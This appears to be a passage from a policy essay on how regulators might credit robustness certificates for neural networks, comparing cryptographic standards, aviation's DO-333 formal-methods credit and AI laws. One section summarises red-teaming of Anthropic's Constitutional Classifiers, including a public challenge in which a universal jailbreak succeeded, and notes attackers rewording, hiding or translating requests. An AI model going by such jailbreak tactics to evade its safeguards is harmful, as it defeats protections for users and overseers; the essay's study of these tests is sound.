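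Cryptographic competitions rest on the principle that researchers gain confidence in a scheme as it survives more attacks (Leiden University, 2026). Robustness certificates have no comparable process. The annual verification contest compares verifiers on set tasks, but it doesn't involve years of attacks on a certified product. Such a process would also be harder to arrange, because many companies want to keep the whole model secret, whereas a cryptographic scheme can be public as long as the key stays secret.

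### How ISO withdrew OCB2

Regulators also need a way to respond when a proof turns out to be wrong. OCB2 is an encryption method that was included in a 2009 ISO standard. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) notes that, because of the method's security proofs, people widely believed it was secure.

On January 7, 2019, soon after the attacks became public, the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), told people to stop using OCB2 and said it was working to remove it from the standard. The new edition, ISO/IEC (2020), omits it. Until that edition appeared, a product could use OCB2 and still conform to the standard, despite the committee's warning.

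If a regulator gives credit for certificates, one bug in a verifier could invalidate the certificates of many products at once. The regulator would need to know which products relied on that version of the verifier and have the power to suspend their credit immediately, without waiting for a new edition of a standard.

### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Developers of commercial aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal methods, which include mathematical proofs about programs. Before the supplement, NASA explains, a company had to justify this as an alternative method. It can now claim credit for formal methods without that justification.

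*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used proofs for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write down what each small piece of code must do, and a tool then tries to prove that the code does it for every permitted input. For example, a function that averages two sensor readings might be required to always return a value between them. Airbus no longer runs the unit tests that these proofs replace. It found that proofs took less work overall, mainly because engineers can easily repeat them after changing the code.

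The credit has several conditions:

- **Justified assumptions.** If the proof assumes that a sensor reading stays within a certain range, the company has to show why it will.
- **Complete requirements.** The company has to show that it has specified an output for all input conditions. A proof cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.
- **A sound tool.** DO-178C does not allow unsound tools.
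- **A match with the product.** Airbus proves properties of the code that engineers write, so it also analyses the compiled code to make sure that the compiler has preserved them.

Airbus still tests how the parts work together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware. The proofs therefore replace certain tests of individual requirements, and the rest of the approval process stays in place.

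These conditions would exclude much current practice in robustness certification. SobolBox's proofs, which its developer calls unsound, would earn no credit. A certificate for a network in exact arithmetic would need further evidence about the network that actually runs. Flight software shows that such evidence can be obtained. Dassault checked that values in its flight-control software stayed within safe ranges, using a tool that calculates with intervals and accounts for floating-point rounding. That tool proved about 85% of the properties, and other proof tools handled the rest.

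Checking the tool can be a substantial project. NASA funded two years of research on how to qualify formal-methods tools for aviation, including theoretical problems that could make them unsound. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a company that uses proofs must still show the same things about the finished program, and must also meet an additional objective for checking the verification itself.

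Aviation's good safety record is better evidence for the DO-178 process as a whole than for proofs. Moy and Ledinot report that, since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. But that version relied mostly on testing, and the record excludes deaths caused by mistakes in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, as its design allowed.

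### Aviation's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied formal methods for neural networks but has not finished its rules. In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They concluded that formal methods can provide evidence about a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger models. The network's output is for maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test whether such evidence would be good enough for a system that controls an aircraft.

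EASA's guidance for machine learning lists robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour among its main challenges. EASA calls the guidance a first set of objectives, not definitive or detailed rules. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet these objectives. According to Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a dedicated industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development in 2026.

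Aviation has experienced regulators, precise requirements and a tradition of formal proof. If it still has no settled method for crediting robustness certificates, regulators in other fields will probably need years to develop one.

### What AI laws and standards ask for

The most direct legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article does not mention certificates or set a radius, and it leaves providers to choose suitable technical solutions.

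Harmonized standards are supposed to make these general duties specific. A provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses. In aviation, EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

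The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including large language models. Like NIST's competitions, Article 55 requires attacks but not proofs. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter appeared in July 2025. The chapter lists techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees among the possible safeguards. Providers who follow it are also expected to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

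ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers certificates most directly and describes how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), discusses formal verification and randomized smoothing as defences against adversarial examples. It warns that formal verification requires a lot of computation and scales poorly.

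| Document | Legal force | Treatment of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems once the rules apply | Does not mention them; a provider could offer them as evidence |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | Lists quantitative guarantees as one option |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Describes how to produce such evidence; sets no minimum radius or certified accuracy |
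| NIST's taxonomy | None | Describes them as a defence with limitations |

None of these documents requires a certificate or states how much weight to give one. A provider who presents a certificate under Article 15 must therefore argue that it is relevant, and the authority must judge that argument without an agreed standard.

### What AI companies rely on

Leading AI companies do not appear to rely on robustness certificates in their safety arguments for language models. Their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and the companies test those safeguards mainly by attacking them. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming also relied on tests.

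Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version raised the refusal rate on users' ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic then invited the public to attack this version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

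Certificates are meant to end this cycle. But the certificates for language models cover only a few changed tokens, whereas the testers could reword requests, hide them in stories or translate them. The tests give weaker assurance about a much more relevant claim. Companies can therefore reasonably prefer the tests for now, as long as they do not present a period without successful attacks as proof that no attack can succeed.

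### Where auditors would examine a certificate

Several companies agreed to closer outside scrutiny in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

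These arrangements could give outsiders the access needed to check a certificate, though they are not specifically about certificates. Unlike a customer who receives only a certified accuracy figure, an auditor inside the company could rerun the verifier, compare the certified model with the deployed one, and read the company's unpublished test results.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both require assessors to redact some of what they publish. For a certificate, the companies could reasonably have the radius for individual inputs redacted, because it can help attackers. But redacting the threat model or the share of inputs without a certificate would make the published result impossible to interpret.

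### Should a regulator require certificates?

A regulator could require certificates, give them limited credit, or treat them as background information. The case for requiring them is strongest where small input changes are a known hazard. Developers rarely bear all the losses from an accident, so without a requirement they may choose a fragile model that scores slightly better on clean data. A requirement would also create demand for better verifiers and for models that are easier to verify.

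The loss of accuracy is a serious objection to requiring a certifiable classifier. Suppose an ordinary classifier would misread 1% of a million clean parcels and a certifiable one would misread 3%, or 20,000 more. Requiring the certifiable classifier would reduce total mistakes only if dust and other small changes caused the ordinary one to make more than 20,000 additional mistakes. The regulator would have to estimate that number before it could know whether the requirement made the warehouse safer.

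A requirement would also encourage companies to certify whatever is easiest. For the digit classifiers in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, lowering the radius by a quarter more than tripled the average certified share. A company that can choose its own radius can meet almost any target without improving the model. If the regulator fixes the radius, the company can still choose easy test images or a network that suits the verifier. For language models, a company could satisfy a badly written rule by certifying that a detector withstands one changed token, even though this would protect almost nobody.

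Cullen and colleagues are most concerned about false assurance. If a company believes its model is certified against attacks, it may see no need for other security measures. They call this "security theater" and compare it to privacy guarantees that companies use mainly as advertising. They acknowledge the argument that a certificate improves security even if it does not make a model completely secure. But they think the word "guarantee" will probably lead people to overestimate the protection and neglect other defences.

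This is a prediction about how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues give no example of a certificate leading a company to drop another defence. The misuse of cryptographic proofs makes the prediction plausible. For instance, users of early versions of TLS received assurances that the theorem did not support.

### Limited credit or background information?

Regulators can avoid most of these problems by treating a certificate as background, which means considering it with the other evidence and promising nothing in advance. NIST has followed a similar policy with security proofs, which are more mature than robustness certificates, and the policy has not stopped designers from offering proofs.

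But this approach gives companies little reason to pay for a certificate, and different officials may treat the same certificate differently. It can also waste good evidence, because an official might give a sound certificate no more weight than a few tests within the same radius.

Limited credit, modeled on DO-333, would let a certificate replace specified tests under specified conditions. The warehouse company could stop testing simulated dust on certified photographs but would continue its other tests. Because the reward is modest, the company would have less reason to pursue a high certified accuracy for its own sake.

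The main drawback is the expertise this requires. Someone has to decide which verifiers are acceptable, check that the certified network matches the product, and notice when a certificate no longer applies. A small regulator may be unable to do this, and giving certificates credit without these checks would create the false assurance that Cullen and colleagues fear.

The best policy depends on the hazard. Giving certificates limited credit makes sense for faults with measurable limits, such as sensor noise, if the regulator can check the conditions. For attackers who adapt, and for language models in general, it is better to treat certificates as background until they cover changes that attackers actually make. Requiring certificates is justified only if evidence shows that small input changes cause harm and that certifiable models are accurate enough for the job. A regulator could start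 with limited credit and add a requirement later, once it has seen the costs of certificates and how much harm they prevent.

### Cullen and colleagues' advice to practitioners

A company must make its own decisions about certificates whatever the regulator does. Cullen and colleagues recommend using a certificate as one source of information in a larger security process, alongside fixed rules, automatic screening and human staff. They point to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which treat risk as something to monitor continuously. A certificate issued once, before launch, does not fit that approach well.

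They also advise against judging a radius by its size alone, because a radius of 2 might contain every other picture in one dataset and none in another. The warehouse could find the smallest distance between a picture of a "flammable" label and one of a "fragile" label. If it is 1.5, the certified radii of those two pictures cannot add up to more than 1.5, because otherwise some picture between them would need both labels. The company can then compare its certified radii with the largest possible ones.

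A company should measure certified accuracy on its own images, because results on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 may not carry over to them. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to report computing time, memory and how easily the work can run in parallel, so that companies can compare methods. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs the model many times, but a company can spread those runs over many processors. Bound propagation may need only one pass, but it takes much more memory.

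Finally, they recommend open code that outsiders can audit. They cite OpenDP as the example to follow, a project that provides privacy software and checks both the code and the proofs behind it. A company can still follow their advice to keep individual certificates confidential by publishing the verifier but not its results for each input.

### What a company should disclose

The practices of NIST, aviation and verification researchers suggest what a company should include with any certificate it uses in a safety argument. The table applies them to the warehouse's label classifier. All the details are invented.

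| Item | Example for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | For each certified photograph, no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel value alters the label that model version 3.1 gives |
| Threat model | Dust on the lens; not stickers, damaged labels or deliberate tampering |
| Confidence level | Deterministic, so no certificate depends on random sampling |
| Verifier and version | Name and version 2.4; a separate program checked every proof |
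| Arithmetic | 32-bit numbers, with a bound on rounding errors in the robot's own hardware |
| Share of inputs covered | Of 10,000 test photographs, 94% correct and certified, 2% wrong but certified, 4% without a certificate |
| Events that void the certificate | Retraining; new camera software or hardware; a dust measurement above 2/255. A new label style voids the 94% figure |
| Attempts to break it | Two outside testers for three weeks; no successful attack within the radius; stickers fooled the classifier on 30% of parcels |

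The exact statement and the threat model should be presented together because a reader needs both to see what the certificate omits. NIST similarly defines in advance which attacks count, and assumes an attacker sees at most 2^64 signatures. In the warehouse example, the threat model shows immediately that the certificate is irrelevant to theft.

If the method relies on sampling, the company should explain the confidence level by stating the risk of error for one certificate and for the whole set. With any method, the certified accuracy is only an estimate for future parcels. If the 94% comes from 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, its margin of error is about half a percentage point. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* urges researchers to report confidence intervals and to test on large, varied sets of new data. If the company picked the most robust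 of several trained models, it should disclose that too.

The entries for the verifier and the arithmetic let other people repeat the calculation and check whether a newly discovered bug affects it. The same paper cites a benchmark aimed at rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong. A company that does not know how its product rounds numbers should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that the certificate covers the deployed network.

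The list of events that void the certificate should name someone responsible for watching for them. Without that person, the list would not have stopped the warehouse from installing new camera software and continuing to cite the old certificate.

The record of attempted attacks should include who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had, whether they were allowed to try attacks outside the certified radius, and which attacks succeeded. NIST requires designers to summarize known attacks on their own schemes. A company that reports the 30% success rate for sticker attacks gives a regulator much more useful information than one that reports only a certificate.
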